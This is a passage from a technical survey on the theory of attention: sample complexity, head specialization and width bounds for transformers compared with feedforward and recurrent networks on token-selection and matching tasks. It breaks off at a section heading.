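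Duranthon and colleagues tested such a gate with a learned threshold and found that its error lies between those of linear attention and the softmax. The gate did worse when sequence length varied, because it doesn't divide by a total. In the extreme case, the signal is zero and the best prediction is the plain average of all tokens. If the length is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the softmax has an error of 0.39 and linear attention 0.5, since linear attention cannot adjust its weights to the length. Normalization therefore gives the softmax an advantage over a simple gate, although a pooled network can also normalize by using a second sum.

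A flattened network could also detect the weak signal by using one ReLU unit per token as a threshold. That takes N units, and each would have to learn the hidden vector separately.

### How training finds the hidden direction

A query that points in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the hidden vector when d is large, so attention initially selects tokens nearly at random. Barnfield and colleagues show that two gradient steps can be enough to change this if the number of examples is proportional to d.

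All the weights start at zero, so attention begins as a plain average of the tokens. The first step moves the output weights towards the difference between the average positive and the average negative sequence, which contains a weak trace of the hidden vector. The query does not change in this step, because its gradient is multiplied by the output weights, which are still zero. For 10 tokens, 3 of them marked, with θ = 6, one sequence in five positive and as many examples as dimensions, the formulas of Barnfield and colleagues give a cosine of 0.75 between the output weights and the hidden vector. With 1,000 tokens and everything else unchanged, the cosine falls to 0.11.

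The second step amplifies this trace. The gradient with respect to the query is the output weights multiplied by a matrix that measures how much the tokens in a sequence differ. In positive sequences, the marked tokens differ from the rest along the hidden vector, so the matrix stretches that direction more than any other. As the number of examples per dimension (n/d) increases, the cosine between the query and the hidden vector approaches 1 or −1, with a gap proportional to d/n.

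A value of −1 means the query directs attention away from the marked tokens. Positive and negative sequences pull the query in opposite directions, and the negative ones can have the stronger effect, for example if they are much more common. Barnfield and colleagues give a formula for the sign, and for the usual logistic loss they recommend a large learning rate for the constant term when positive sequences are rare. The model then classifies the negative sequences with confidence after the first step, so they contribute little to the second. With a poorly aligned query, the attention classifier can perform worse than a linear one.

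They then trained the output weights to convergence on new examples. For squared loss without regularization, they could also compare the two linear classifiers. Both approach the same error as the number of examples grows, but the excess error is N times as large for the classifier with separate weights for each position, so it needs N times as many examples to get equally close to the limit. The pooled classifier has no input-dependent mixing, so this factor is due entirely to weight sharing.

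Longer training strengthens a query that already points in roughly the right direction. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (2026) describes this as positive feedback: better alignment puts more weight on the informative tokens, which further improves the alignment. In that model, too, training recovers the hidden direction only up to sign.

For single-location regression, Marion and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the population loss finds both hidden directions, k\* and v\*, up to a common sign that does not affect the output. The proof requires training to start with the learned k perpendicular to v\*, the learned v perpendicular to k\*, and k and v perpendicular to each other. Nobody can arrange this exactly without knowing k\* and v\*, but random vectors in many dimensions come close. In experiments with 10 tokens of 400 numbers each, training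 from random starts found both directions when the researchers gradually reduced the scale of the scores, but did not do so consistently when they kept the scale constant. A complete transformer layer also learned the task in their tests.

Duranthon and colleagues studied training on a finite number of examples, again proportional to d. They predicted the error of the best possible fit with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and compared it with the error an ordinary optimization algorithm reached from a random start. With three tokens, the two agreed closely, so bad local minima did not seem to be a problem. Softmax attention had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested.

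Several heads take longer to train than one. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) use a signal with a constant part and a part whose sign changes at random from one sequence to the next. Two heads can each look for one sign, whereas a single head would have to pick one. All the heads first learned the constant part together, which takes a number of examples proportional to d, the number of values per token. They began to specialize only after a number of examples proportional to d log d, which took about ten times as long when d was 10,000. Heads that never specialize add noise to the output, and an ordinary softmax cannot switch them off because its weights always sum to one.

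### The speed-up from tied weights

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much faster an attention-like model learns than a fully connected one. In a sequence single-index model, the target is a function of the numbers z₁, …, z_N, where zᵢ is the component of token i along one hidden direction. In this analysis, stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

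The time this takes depends mainly on the lowest degree k of a polynomial in z₁, …, z_N that is correlated with the target. For the target z₁ + z₂, k is 1, and for z₁z₂ it is 2. A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with the hidden one, and the slope of the loss is proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1, so for high k the loss is almost flat at the start. The number of steps grows like d for k = 1, like d log² d for k = 2, and like d^{k−1} for larger k. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, this is on the order of a billion steps.

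To measure the effect of sequence length, Arnaboldi and colleagues compare two networks with a single unit. The tied network multiplies every token by the same weight vector, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function. The untied network does the same with a separate weight vector for each position. For the target

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i^2-1),$$

the tied network learns faster by a factor of order N², although it has only N times fewer parameters. All N tokens push the same vector in the same direction, so its overlap grows N times as fast. This also allows a learning rate about N times as high. Simulations with d = 1,000 confirmed the N² growth.

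Neither network in this comparison has attention weights that depend on the input. Arnaboldi and colleagues connect the result to attention by noting that, for one choice of output, attention without the softmax reduces to the tied network. The N² therefore measures the benefit of weight sharing, which a convolution followed by pooling would also have.

The speed-up also depends on the target. Their formula gives no growth with N for a target that uses only one fixed token, such as z₁² − 1. The tied network cannot learn z₁² − z₂² in any number of steps, because it receives only the sum of the tokens, and that sum is uncorrelated with a target that changes sign when the two tokens are swapped.

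Arnaboldi and colleagues also found a case in which gradient descent reliably converges to the worse of two solutions. The target mixes an attention pattern that depends on the content of two tokens with one that depends only on their positions. When the positional pattern has a share of 0.67, weights that follow the content have the lowest loss. But the loss initially falls most steeply towards weights that follow the positions, and most training runs ended there. The theory predicts that the outcome switches at a share of about 0.64, and 64 runs for each setting agreed well with that. Sparse token selection doesn't have this problem because every position is equally likely to be named, so no fixed pattern of positions is better than the plain average with which training starts.

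## How many training examples each architecture needs

The proof that gradient descent solves sparse token selection assumes unlimited data. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues instead limit the data, allow unlimited computation, and ask how the number of training examples must grow with sequence length.

In their task, sparse token regression (qSTR), token i holds a data vector x_i of d numbers and an ordered list of q positions, t_{i1} to t_{iq}. The correct output at token i is

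$$y_i=g(x_{t_{i1}},\dots,x_{t_{iq}}).$$

The function g turns q data vectors into one number and is the same for every token and every sequence. The learner has to infer g from n example sequences. For example, with d = 1 and q = 2, g could subtract the second data value from the first, so a token with the list (9, 2) would have to output x₉ − x₂. If g is the average, the task is sparse averaging. In the simple form of the task, all tokens in a sequence hold the same list, so each sequence has one query and one answer.

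The table summarizes how many examples each architecture needs according to Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues.

| Architecture | One shared query | A separate query for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with q heads | Almost independent of N | Almost independent of N |
| Recurrent network | Almost independent of N | At least N^c for some constant c > 0 |
| Flattened feedforward network | About Nd or more | About Nd or more |

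"Almost independent" means that the number of training examples grows only as a power of log N. The lower bounds apply to particular training rules, and their meaning depends heavily on which rules.

### Why a flattened network needs Nd examples

The proof for flattened networks uses the easiest version of the task, with one shared query, q = 1 and a linear g. The output is the component of the named token along an unknown unit vector u. The data are independent standard Gaussians, and every position is equally likely to be named. As in the width bounds, the later layers may compute any function of Wx and the pointer.

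Let w be one row of W. The network's output on training sequence x⁽ⁱ⁾ depends on w only through the inner product of w and x⁽ⁱ⁾, so the gradient of that example's loss with respect to w is a multiple of x⁽ⁱ⁾. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. With a penalty of strength λ, training can only come to rest where the two gradients cancel:

$$\lambda w=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,x^{(i)} .$$

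Every row w of W is then a linear combination of the n training inputs. Any part of w perpendicular to all of them adds to the penalty without affecting the training loss, so weight decay removes it.

The first layer's output therefore depends only on a new sequence's projection onto an n-dimensional space, even if the layer has infinitely many units. The layer discards the other Nd − n directions, just as a network with too few units does.

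To calculate the resulting error, let V be a matrix whose n rows have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and span the training inputs. Let a be the vector of Nd numbers that has u at the named position and zeros elsewhere, so that the correct output is the inner product of a and x. Given Vx, the remaining variance of the output is 1 − ‖Va‖². The n rows of V have a total squared length of n, spread over Nd coordinates, so ‖Va‖² averages n/(Nd) over all positions and all directions u. For at least one u, the expected squared error is therefore at least

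$$1-\frac{n}{Nd}.$$

A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. For N = 2,048 and d = 64, a network trained on 10,000 examples still has an error of at least 0.92, and reducing the error to 0.5 takes at least 65,536 examples.

A learner that could look up the named token would need only 64 examples, which give 64 linear equations for the 64 entries of u. A flattened network needs more because it has separate weights for each position, and an example that covers one position's weights does little for another's. This difficulty is separate from learning u, since the proof holds even if the later layers are given u exactly. The bound is also close to the number of examples needed by a learner that fits a separate copy of u at each position. Each position must then be named at least d times, which takes somewhat more than Nd examples in total.

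### Which training rules the bound covers

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove the bound for any training rule that ends at a stationary point of the loss with an L2 penalty on W. The bound also holds for rules that choose the smallest W among networks whose training loss is below some tolerance. The loss can be any function.

Without weight decay, however, the random initial weights remain. If the first layer has at least Nd units, these weights preserve the whole sequence. Later layers of unlimited power could then undo the random matrix and run a transformer on the recovered tokens. Such a network is impractical, but it shows that the bound comes from a training rule that erases initial weights in directions unseen in training, not from limits on what the network can represent. Stopping training early has a similar effect to omitting weight decay, because weight decay needs time to remove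 the initial weights.

The theorem also gives no bound for training with an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares. This penalty favours rows with few nonzero entries, and these need not be combinations of the training inputs. It would suit the gating network described earlier, in which each unit reads one data number and one pointer entry. The theorem does not cover the optimizer Adam either, because Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, and the rescaled gradient is generally no longer a combination of training inputs.

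The most important exception to the lower bound is a network whose first layer shares weights across positions. The gradient for those weights sums over all positions, so one training sequence contributes N vectors of d numbers instead of one vector of Nd numbers. A single Gaussian sequence with at least d tokens then spans all d dimensions, and the bound no longer applies. On the task with one shared query, the factor N therefore comes from using separate weights for each position, as did the gap in width.

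Barnfield and colleagues explain the factor of N between their two linear classifiers in a similar way. The flattened classifier works in N times as many dimensions as the pooled one, so training it on n examples is like training the pooled one on only n/N.

### Why the transformer's count hardly depends on N

The upper bound for transformers starts with the construction described earlier, in which each of q heads retrieves one named token. Each head's query-key matrix, the product of the query and key matrices, is zero except for a block that is a multiple of the identity. The token-wise layer receives the q retrieved vectors side by side and computes g. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assume that one hidden layer of m_g units approximates g well, so the main difficulty is finding the tokens. Separate heads are necessary in general because a nonlinear g may need more than the average of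 the named tokens.

The remaining step is to show that n examples are enough to pick out a good network from all the transformers of this size. The proof uses covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function in a class is within a given tolerance of one of them. If the logarithm of this number is much smaller than n, then with high probability every network in the class has a training error close to its true error. The network with the lowest training error is then nearly the best one. For networks with bounded weights, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly the number of weights multiplied by logarithmic factors.

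A small change in the query-key matrix has a small effect on the output at any sequence length. The softmax combines N tokens, but if no score changes by more than δ, the attention weights change by at most 2δ in total, however large N is.

Besides the error in approximating g, the resulting bound on the transformer's error is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_g\,q(d+q)+q^3+qd^2}{n}} .$$

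This form assumes that one clips the outputs at a large constant; without clipping, there is an extra factor that depends on N at most through logarithms. The first term comes from the token-wise layer and the others from the query-key matrices. N appears only in logarithms, through the length of the position codes, the size of the weights and the largest data value likely to occur.

For q = 1, d = 64 and a linear g, two ReLU units are enough, so the numerator is 4,227, of which d² accounts for 4,096. With the hidden factors set to 1, about 423,000 examples are enough for the transformer to reach an error of 0.1. At N = 2,048, this is more than the lower bound of roughly 118,000 examples for a flattened network with the same error. The two bounds cross at about 7,300 tokens, so the theorems separate the architectures for long sequences but give little indication of which needs fewer examples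 at moderate lengths.

The transformer's bound is probably loose, because it counts every entry of the query-key matrix, and the construction sets most of them to zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues give the minimum for any learner as order qd, or 64 here. They suggest that analyzing training could bring the bound closer to this minimum. When they trained a transformer with separate query and key matrices on sequences of 100 tokens, the product of the two matrices matched the construction.

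### Recurrent networks with one query and with many

The recurrent networks in this comparison read the sequence in both directions, with a separate memory for each. With one shared query, every token holds the same pointers, so the network can compare the pointers with the current position and add the token's data to the memory if they match.

The network must add exactly zero for every token except the q named ones, since an error of ε at each step could add up to Nε. In the construction of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, a final ReLU layer sets small values to zero, so only the q named tokens contribute error, at most √q ε in total.

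In this construction, the memory is a sum of one function applied to each token, and its current value never affects what is added, so the network is essentially the pooled network. The theorem requires the memory to have little influence on its own updates, at most 1/N by the paper's measure. Without this restriction, existing proof methods give a sample complexity that grows linearly with N.

When each token has its own query, the memory must hold enough information to answer for any position the token might point to. For a given token j, each sequence determines a list of correct outputs, one for every position that j might point to. With Gaussian data, the number of sequences whose lists are all far apart can be exponential in N. To answer accurately, the network needs memory states at token j that are far enough apart to distinguish these lists. A memory of bounded length has room for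 that many distinct states only if it has N dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The weights that read the memory must also be large enough to amplify small differences between states.

Large weights matter because the lower bound applies to learners that choose the smallest weights that fit the training data. In this analysis, each training example provides the correct output at one random token. A network can memorize n such outputs without using its memory. It projects the n tokens to distinct points on a line and uses n ReLU units to fit a piecewise linear function through the correct outputs. The sum of its squared weights is at most of order n³, regardless of N. When there are few examples, memorizing takes smaller weights than solving the task, so the learner memorizes and fails on new sequences.

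Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues state only that the number of examples must exceed some positive power of N, but their proof suggests that this power is small. If the output network has two layers, solving the task requires a sum of squared weights of about √N, up to logarithmic factors. Memorizing n training examples is therefore guaranteed to require a smaller sum only while n is below roughly N^{1/6}. With the constants set to 1, that rules out learning from fewer than ten examples when N is a million. The theorem proves that the number of examples must grow with N for this learning rule, but the bound is far too weak to predict how much data a recurrent network needs.

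### What the experiments measured

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also counted how many examples each architecture needed in practice to reach a fixed test error. They used q = 1, a linear g, 10 numbers of data per token, and position codes of about 5 log N numbers. They averaged the results over five runs.

With separate queries and an error threshold of 0.7, both the flattened and the recurrent network needed many examples for long sequences. With one shared query and a threshold of 0.02, the number of examples the recurrent network needed grew much more slowly with sequence length N than the flattened network's and was closer to the transformer's.

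If the correct outputs have a variance of 1, as in the theorems, a network passes the 0.7 threshold once it explains 30 per cent of the variance. That experiment therefore measures how soon an architecture starts to learn the task, whereas a threshold of 0.02 requires an almost complete solution. For a flattened network with d = 10, the lower bound is 3N examples for the 0.7 threshold and 9.8N for the 0.02 threshold.

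However, the experiments do not test the argument behind that bound. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which rescales coordinates in the way the theorem excludes. Training was also online, with new examples at every step, so an architecture that needs many steps also uses many examples. The results could reflect slow optimization as well as a lack of information in the data.

Sanford and colleagues had made a smaller comparison in 2023 on sparse averaging with N = 20, q = 3 and d = 4, using a fixed set of 1,000 training sequences. Each token had 32 numbers, including its own position code and three pointer codes. They trained an attention unit with an embedding dimension of 100, a flattened network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with two layers and a state of 800 numbers. Over five runs, only the attention unit performed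 well on new sequences, and this held when they varied the architectures.

Neither lower bound explains why the flattened network failed. Nd is only 80 here, so the network had more than three times as many units and more than twelve times as many examples as the bounds require. It may still have had too few units to handle the pointers, since the simple gating solution for 20 separate queries takes N²d, or 1,600, hidden units in one layer, even when the pointers are one-hot. Attention learned the task from a modest dataset, but the experiment does not establish whether the flattened network lacked data or units.

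### VC dimension and the cost of length

The VC dimension is a more general way to estimate sample complexity for networks that answer yes or no. It is the largest number of inputs for which a network can produce every possible combination of answers by varying its weights. For example, a rule that answers "yes" to all numbers above an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because it can give a single number either answer but cannot answer "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger.

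If some network in the class always answers correctly, the number of examples that guarantees an error rate of ε is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε. For worst-case data, no learner can reach that error rate with substantially fewer examples.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, calculated the VC dimension of transformers with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score and averages any ties. For P adjustable weights and L layers, it is at most of order

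$$LP\log(NP),$$

and some transformers of this size reach at least order LP log(NP/L). The corresponding bounds for feedforward ReLU networks are LP log P and LP log(P/L). The sequence length therefore adds only a logarithm. With a million weights and N = 2,048, log(NP) is about 1.55 times log P.

The upper bound comes from counting discrete decisions. For a fixed set of n sequences, the weights determine which ReLU units are active and which tokens have the highest scores. Each comparison between two scores depends on the sign of a polynomial in the weights. With n sequences, at most about P heads, N queries and N² pairs of tokens, there are on the order of nPN³ comparisons per layer. Warren's theorem limits the number of sign patterns of m polynomials in P variables to roughly (m/P)^P, apart from the effect of their degree. Over L layers, the logarithm of the number of patterns is then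 of order LP log(nNP), since cubing N only triples its logarithm. Producing all 2ⁿ combinations of answers requires this logarithm to be at least of order n, which gives the bound.

The lower bound uses the sequence as a look-up table. Suppose N = 2,049 and 2,048 of the positions store every 11-bit pattern, one per position. One weight specifies a position, and the answer for the i-th of 11 test sequences is the i-th bit stored there. Changing that weight alone can therefore produce any combination of 11 answers. Yang and colleagues extend this to L layers by packing L positions into the digits of one weight, with each layer reading the next position.

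That construction needs weights with many digits. If each of the P weights has p bits, there are at most 2^{pP} different networks, so the VC dimension is at most pP at any sequence length. For example, an attention unit with 7,396 weights of 16 bits each has a VC dimension of at most 118,336.

In the earlier look-up example, with N = 2,048 and d = 64, the dense attention unit has few parameters, while its flattened counterpart has 17.4 billion first-layer weights. The attention unit is therefore guaranteed to learn from a moderate number of examples, provided that training finds the best fit. The flattened network's large parameter count does not prove that it needs billions of examples, because the VC lower bound applies to the hardest task a network can represent. Look-up is much easier, and about Nd, or 131,072, examples may be enough, so Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues needed a separate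 argument for their lower bound.

The guarantee also comes mostly from weight sharing. The same sign-counting argument works for a pooled ReLU network that applies P shared weights to N tokens, because each unit then has N signs per sequence instead of one. The pooled network with 13,050 weights therefore has a similar guarantee for one shared query, but not for N separate queries, which would require more weights as N grows.

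This bound does not apply to practical transformers, which use a softmax. The polynomial argument fails because the softmax contains an exponential, and the best upper bound known to Yang and colleagues for softmax transformers with unrestricted weights grows like a power of N. Earlier work avoided this problem by limiting the size of the weights. Some of the resulting bounds do not depend on N, but one grows exponentially with depth and another grows with the square of the number of parameters. The bound for sparse token regression covers the softmax because it also limits the weights, and the multiplier in the construction only has to grow like log N.

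Yang and colleagues also studied transformers that write N′ intermediate tokens before giving an answer. If the training data include all these tokens, the sample complexity is of order LP log((N + N′)P)/ε, up to a few logarithmic factors. A learner achieves this by choosing any network that reproduces every intermediate token in the data. In the worst case, no other way of using these tokens can reduce the number of examples by much.

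### How much data heads need to specialize

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study how the size of the dataset affects when a transformer's heads take on different roles, which a guarantee for the best-fitting multi-head transformer does not show. They use the model of Sagitova and colleagues, in which the network must find and output the one token that contains a hidden signal. They let n and d grow together, keep the sequence length fixed, and calculate the weights that minimize the L2-penalized training loss.

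In one version, the signal again has a constant part and a part of random sign. Below a critical value of n/d, both heads learn the constant part and attend to the same tokens. Above it, each head adapts to one of the two signs. The difference between the heads grows continuously from the critical point, where the test error abruptly starts to fall faster. Experiments with 10 tokens of 2,000 numbers each agreed with the predicted curves.

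When several signals of different strength vary independently, the heads learn them one at a time as the dataset grows, starting with the strongest. In an example with four heads, sequences of five tokens, and two signals of strengths 5 and 4, the network first learned neither signal, then the stronger one, then both. Before the dataset was large enough for the network to learn the stronger signal, adding data initially increased the test error because the heads were fitting noise. The heads need more data to learn the signals than an ideal statistical method would need to detect them.

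Catteau and colleagues found that, with a weak penalty, there was a range of dataset sizes in which the two attention heads had different weights but responded equally to the hidden signals. The heads differed because they had fitted chance patterns in the training set, which delayed real specialization. Different attention patterns in a trained model therefore don't by themselves show that its heads have different functions.

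These results also help explain why training from a random start needed a number of examples proportional to d log d in the work of Sagitova and colleagues, whereas the threshold with a fixed dataset is proportional to d. Catteau and colleagues show that, in a limit with a strong penalty and very small initial weights, the curvature of the loss at zero determines both the critical dataset size and the time at which heads specialize during training. The training time has an additional factor of log d because the heads start with only a tiny overlap with the signal, which gradient descent has to amplify even when the data contain enough information.

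The calculations use the replica method and assume a symmetry that Catteau and colleagues did not prove for this problem, although their simulations support it. They also trained small versions of the language model BERT from scratch on text datasets of different sizes, with five runs per size. To measure specialization, they checked how often the best attention head linked a word to its grammatical parent, such as an object to its verb. The accuracy rose sharply and the learning curves changed abruptly over the same limited range of dataset sizes. Unlike the theory, the experiment used the weights with the lowest validation loss during training, so the rise could still depend partly on how the models were trained.

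## Tasks that need many heads, large width or more layers in a transformer

In sparse averaging and sparse token regression, each token includes the positions needed to compute its output. In a matching task, the model must instead identify a token's partners by their contents, and a single attention layer can be narrow only if it matches the token with one partner at a time.

### Finding one partner

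Sanford and colleagues define pair matching on sequences in which token i holds a whole number x_i between 1 and M. The output at token i is 1 if the sequence contains an x_j for which x_i + x_j is a multiple of M, and 0 otherwise. With M = 100, the output at a token holding 37 is 1 only if another token holds 63. One attention unit of embedding dimension 3 solves this task at any sequence length.

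The construction places the numbers on a circle, with x_i at the angle θ_i = 2πx_i/M. Token i has the query c(cos θ_i, sin θ_i, 1) and the key (cos θ_i, −sin θ_i, 0), so the score between tokens i and j is

$$c\,\cos(\theta_i+\theta_j).$$

The score reaches its maximum, c, exactly when the two numbers add up to a multiple of M. For M = 100, a sum that is off by 1 scores about 0.998c. With c = 10,000 the gap is about 20, and 1,000 such near misses together get less than 0.001 per cent of the weight of one match. In general c grows like M² log N, so representing it takes only logarithmically many more bits.

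Softmax weights sum to 1 even when no token matches the query. Sanford and colleagues therefore append a blank token to take the weight when there is no match. Its key is (0, 0, 1), which scores exactly c with every query. The blank token has the value 0 and all others have the value 1, so the output is close to 0 without a match and at least about 1/2 with one. Two ReLU units then convert the output to exactly 0 or 1.

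A flattened feedforward network cannot do this with so few numbers. Suppose Alice holds the first half of the sequence and Bob the second, and each has a set of numbers. Alice encodes each number k in her set as the token k, and Bob encodes each k in his as M − k, so a match exists exactly when the sets overlap. Alice only has to send Bob her share of the first layer's weighted sums, so w units of p bits must satisfy wp ≥ N/2, however deep the network is. This is a short derivation rather than a published theorem, but it suggests that attention has the advantage on pair matching, as it does on sparse averaging.

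### Finding two partners at once

In triple matching, the output at token i is 1 if two other tokens hold numbers that, added to x_i, give a multiple of M. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single attention layer with H heads can do this only if mpH is at least a constant times

$$\frac{N}{\log\log N}.$$

At fixed precision, the number of heads times the embedding dimension must therefore grow almost in proportion to N.

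The proof again uses set disjointness. Token 1 holds 0, and Alice and Bob control half of the remaining tokens each. For every number i from 2 to (N + 1)/2, Alice has a token that holds i if i is in her set and 1 if it isn't. Bob has a token that holds M − i or 1 by the same rule. Since 0 + i + (M − i) = M, token 1 belongs to a triple exactly when some i is in both sets. (The published formula also lets a token be used twice, in which case the 0 forms a triple with itself. The reduction needs three different positions, or slightly different numbers.)

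As in the bound for pooling, Alice and Bob exchange subtotals over their own tokens. Here the subtotals are m + 1 numbers per head, and the log log N allows for rounding.

The task is hard because attention scores tokens in pairs. Token 1 always holds 0, so its query never changes, and the score it gives a token depends only on that token's number. It can't score a token holding 7 higher when another token holds M − 7. The layer is therefore a pooled network that sums a function of each token separately, and the sums have to preserve nearly all the information about Alice's set.

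*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) shows that using more digits does not get around the bound. It divides the input positions into two parts and treats the second part as adjustable weights, which turns a yes-or-no task into a family of rules with a VC dimension. The task's splitting VC dimension is the largest VC dimension over all such divisions. For a one-layer transformer to perform the task, even with infinite precision, the largest of its embedding dimension, number of heads and output network size must be at least some fixed power of the splitting VC dimension.

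For triple matching, the splitting VC dimension is at least (N − 1)/2, because choosing Bob's set can produce any combination of answers on Alice's single-number sets. The second part of the input affects the output only through m + 1 real numbers per head, and a small network with few adjustable numbers has a small VC dimension. Unlike the proof by Sanford and colleagues, this one has to count the size of the output network, since one number with unlimited digits could otherwise carry the whole sequence to it. The exponent is unspecified, so the result shows that the size must grow polynomially but not how fast.

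Feedforward networks face a similar limit on triple matching. By the reduction above, the first layer of a flattened network of any depth needs wp ≥ (N − 1)/2. A one-layer transformer can also solve the task with an embedding dimension of about N, by copying the whole sequence into every token. So on this task one layer of attention no longer has an advantage in width over a flattened network, but it has no disadvantage either.

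### Hints and three-way scores

Sanford and colleagues think purely three-way tasks are rare in practice. A language model can link a subject, a verb and an object because they are usually close together, or because it can link two of them first. Two easier versions of triple matching capture these cases.

In the first, the two partners must be neighbours, so token i needs a j for which x_i + x_j + x_{j+1} is a multiple of M. Two layers with m = 3 are enough. The first layer adds each number to its right-hand neighbour, and the second solves pair matching on the sums.

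In the second, all three tokens must lie within K positions of each other. One layer is then enough, with m of order K log N. Attention uses sparse averaging to collect the 2K + 1 tokens around position i, and keeps each token's number in a separate coordinate so that the average does not blend them. The token-wise layer then checks all the triples in this window. For K = 10, that layer receives 21 numbers, whatever the sequence length.

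Without such hints, one can change attention itself. In third-order attention, each token scores every pair of other tokens, and the softmax runs over all N² pairs. Since

$$\cos(a+b+c)=\cos a\cos b\cos c-\cos a\sin b\sin c-\sin a\cos b\sin c-\sin a\sin b\cos c,$$

four coordinates give the three-way version of the cosine score and a fifth handles the blank token, so m = 5 is enough. The price is arithmetic. For N = 2,048, one head computes 8.6 billion scores instead of 4.2 million.

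Kozachinskiy and colleagues reduce this cost with Strassen attention, which scores tokens i, j and k by adding three ordinary inner products, one for each pair. The score can still depend on the sum of all three numbers. For example, it can equal −(x_i + x_j + x_k − M)², because expanding the square gives products of two numbers but none of three. This score is highest when the three numbers add up to M, and further heads can cover other multiples of M.

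The exponential of such a score is a product of three factors, each involving two tokens, so summing over j amounts to multiplying two N by N matrices. Fast algorithms do this with fewer than N³ multiplications. For N = 2,048, Strassen's classical method uses about 2 billion multiplications instead of 8.6 billion. Memory grows only as N². In experiments on triple matching and three composition tasks, Strassen attention was considerably more accurate than standard attention and trained faster than the other three-way mechanisms.

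### Whether more layers help with triples

A two-layer transformer can handle the inputs in the one-layer proof with a constant embedding dimension. The first layer uses pair matching to detect whether each of Alice's tokens has its partner present. The second layer then computes, at token 1, whether any token has a partner, so two-layer transformers can provably be much smaller than one-layer transformers on these inputs.

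The same method can compute any single token's output in the full task. For token 1, one layer sends x₁ to all tokens, a second searches for a partner for each sum x₁ + x_j, and a third collects the results. But computing all N outputs at once would require a search for N different sums at each token j. As with sparse averaging by pooling, the task is difficult because there are many queries instead of one.

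Sanford and colleagues conjecture that more layers don't help with the full task, and that the product of the number of heads H, embedding dimension m, precision p and depth L must grow like some power of N. They give a heuristic argument based on random numbers with one hidden triple. If a token can take in about mp more inputs per head in each layer, then after L layers it depends on at most mpHL inputs. Unless mpHL is at least of order √N, probably no token depends on two members of the triple.

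The assumption that a token depends on only a few inputs fails for pair matching, where every output depends on all N tokens even though m is 3. This is possible because a weighted sum can compute a property of the whole sequence without storing the sequence.

A proof would be difficult for another reason. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) shows how a transformer can simulate circuits whose gates only count how many of their inputs are 1. The transformer may use different weights at different positions, much as the unrestricted token-wise layers in the conjecture do. A proof that some task requires an 18-layer transformer to have size N^ε would therefore show that circuits of depth 3 need at least about N^{1+ε/2} wires for that task, which would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. This implication holds for transformers in which every token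 attends to the whole sequence, as in the conjecture.

This obstacle does not arise for flattened feedforward networks, because the disjointness argument covers every depth. The argument therefore proves for them what is only conjectured for transformers.

### Heads for separate tokens

For a nonlinear function of q named tokens, the average that one head returns is usually not enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for a suitable function with variance 1, a one-layer transformer has an expected squared error of at least

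$$1-\frac{(q+d)H}{qd},$$

even with unlimited training data.

The task of summing the squared lengths of the q named tokens shows where this formula comes from. With Gaussian data, the sum depends equally on qd independent numbers. A head's score for each token depends on the token's data along only one direction, so the scores provide at most q of these numbers. The scores determine the weights, and the head then outputs one weighted average, which provides at most d more. H heads therefore account for at most H(q + d) of the qd numbers, and the variance from the rest remains as error.

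With q = 10 and d = 64, the error is at least 0.42 with five heads and at least 0.075 with eight, but with nine the bound is negative. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues say in summary that the task can't be learned with fewer than q heads, but for q − 1 heads the formula supports this only if d is greater than q(q − 1), which is 90 here.

The bound also depends on attention coming before any nonlinear layer. If a token-wise layer first computed each token's squared length, one head could average the results. This shortcut is not available in general for functions that do not split into one term per token.

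The bound concerns only how a transformer should divide its width among heads, so the comparison with feedforward networks does not change.

### What too few heads cost

Yu and colleagues study tasks in which the answer combines D features, each the minimum of some function over at least a quarter of the tokens. A simple example with D = 2 is adding the largest and smallest numbers in a sequence. With D heads of embedding dimension 2, each head can find one feature, and the number of parameters grows as a power of 1/ε that does not depend on N.

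With fewer heads, one of them has to serve several features. A sharp softmax that selects the largest number returns nothing about the smallest. To keep both, the head has to squeeze information about many tokens into m numbers, and the feedforward part has to disentangle them. Yu and colleagues prove that, with H < D heads, the number of parameters for an error of ε must grow at least like ε^{−k}, where

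$$k=\frac{N/4-H-D+1}{(m+1)H+1}-1 .$$

For a fixed m, this is exponential in the sequence length. The table gives k for one head, D = 2 and N = 2,048.

| Embedding dimension m | Exponent k |
|---|---|
| 2 | 126.5 |
| 16 | 27.3 |
| 64 | 6.7 |
| 128 | 2.9 |

At ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 10¹²⁶ parameters in the first row and fewer than a thousand in the last, ignoring constants. It is therefore strong for very narrow heads but weak for heads of ordinary size. It assumes bounded weights and a feedforward part with one hidden layer. Yu and colleagues note that extremely large weights would avoid the bound, and that five layers would reduce the exponent to k/4.

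On this task, a feedforward network does better than a transformer with only one head. A flattened network can find both the maximum and the minimum of 2,048 numbers between 0 and 1 exactly, with about 8,200 units in 11 layers, by comparing numbers two at a time using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). However, a second head also removes the transformer's difficulty.

### How many heads a Boolean function needs

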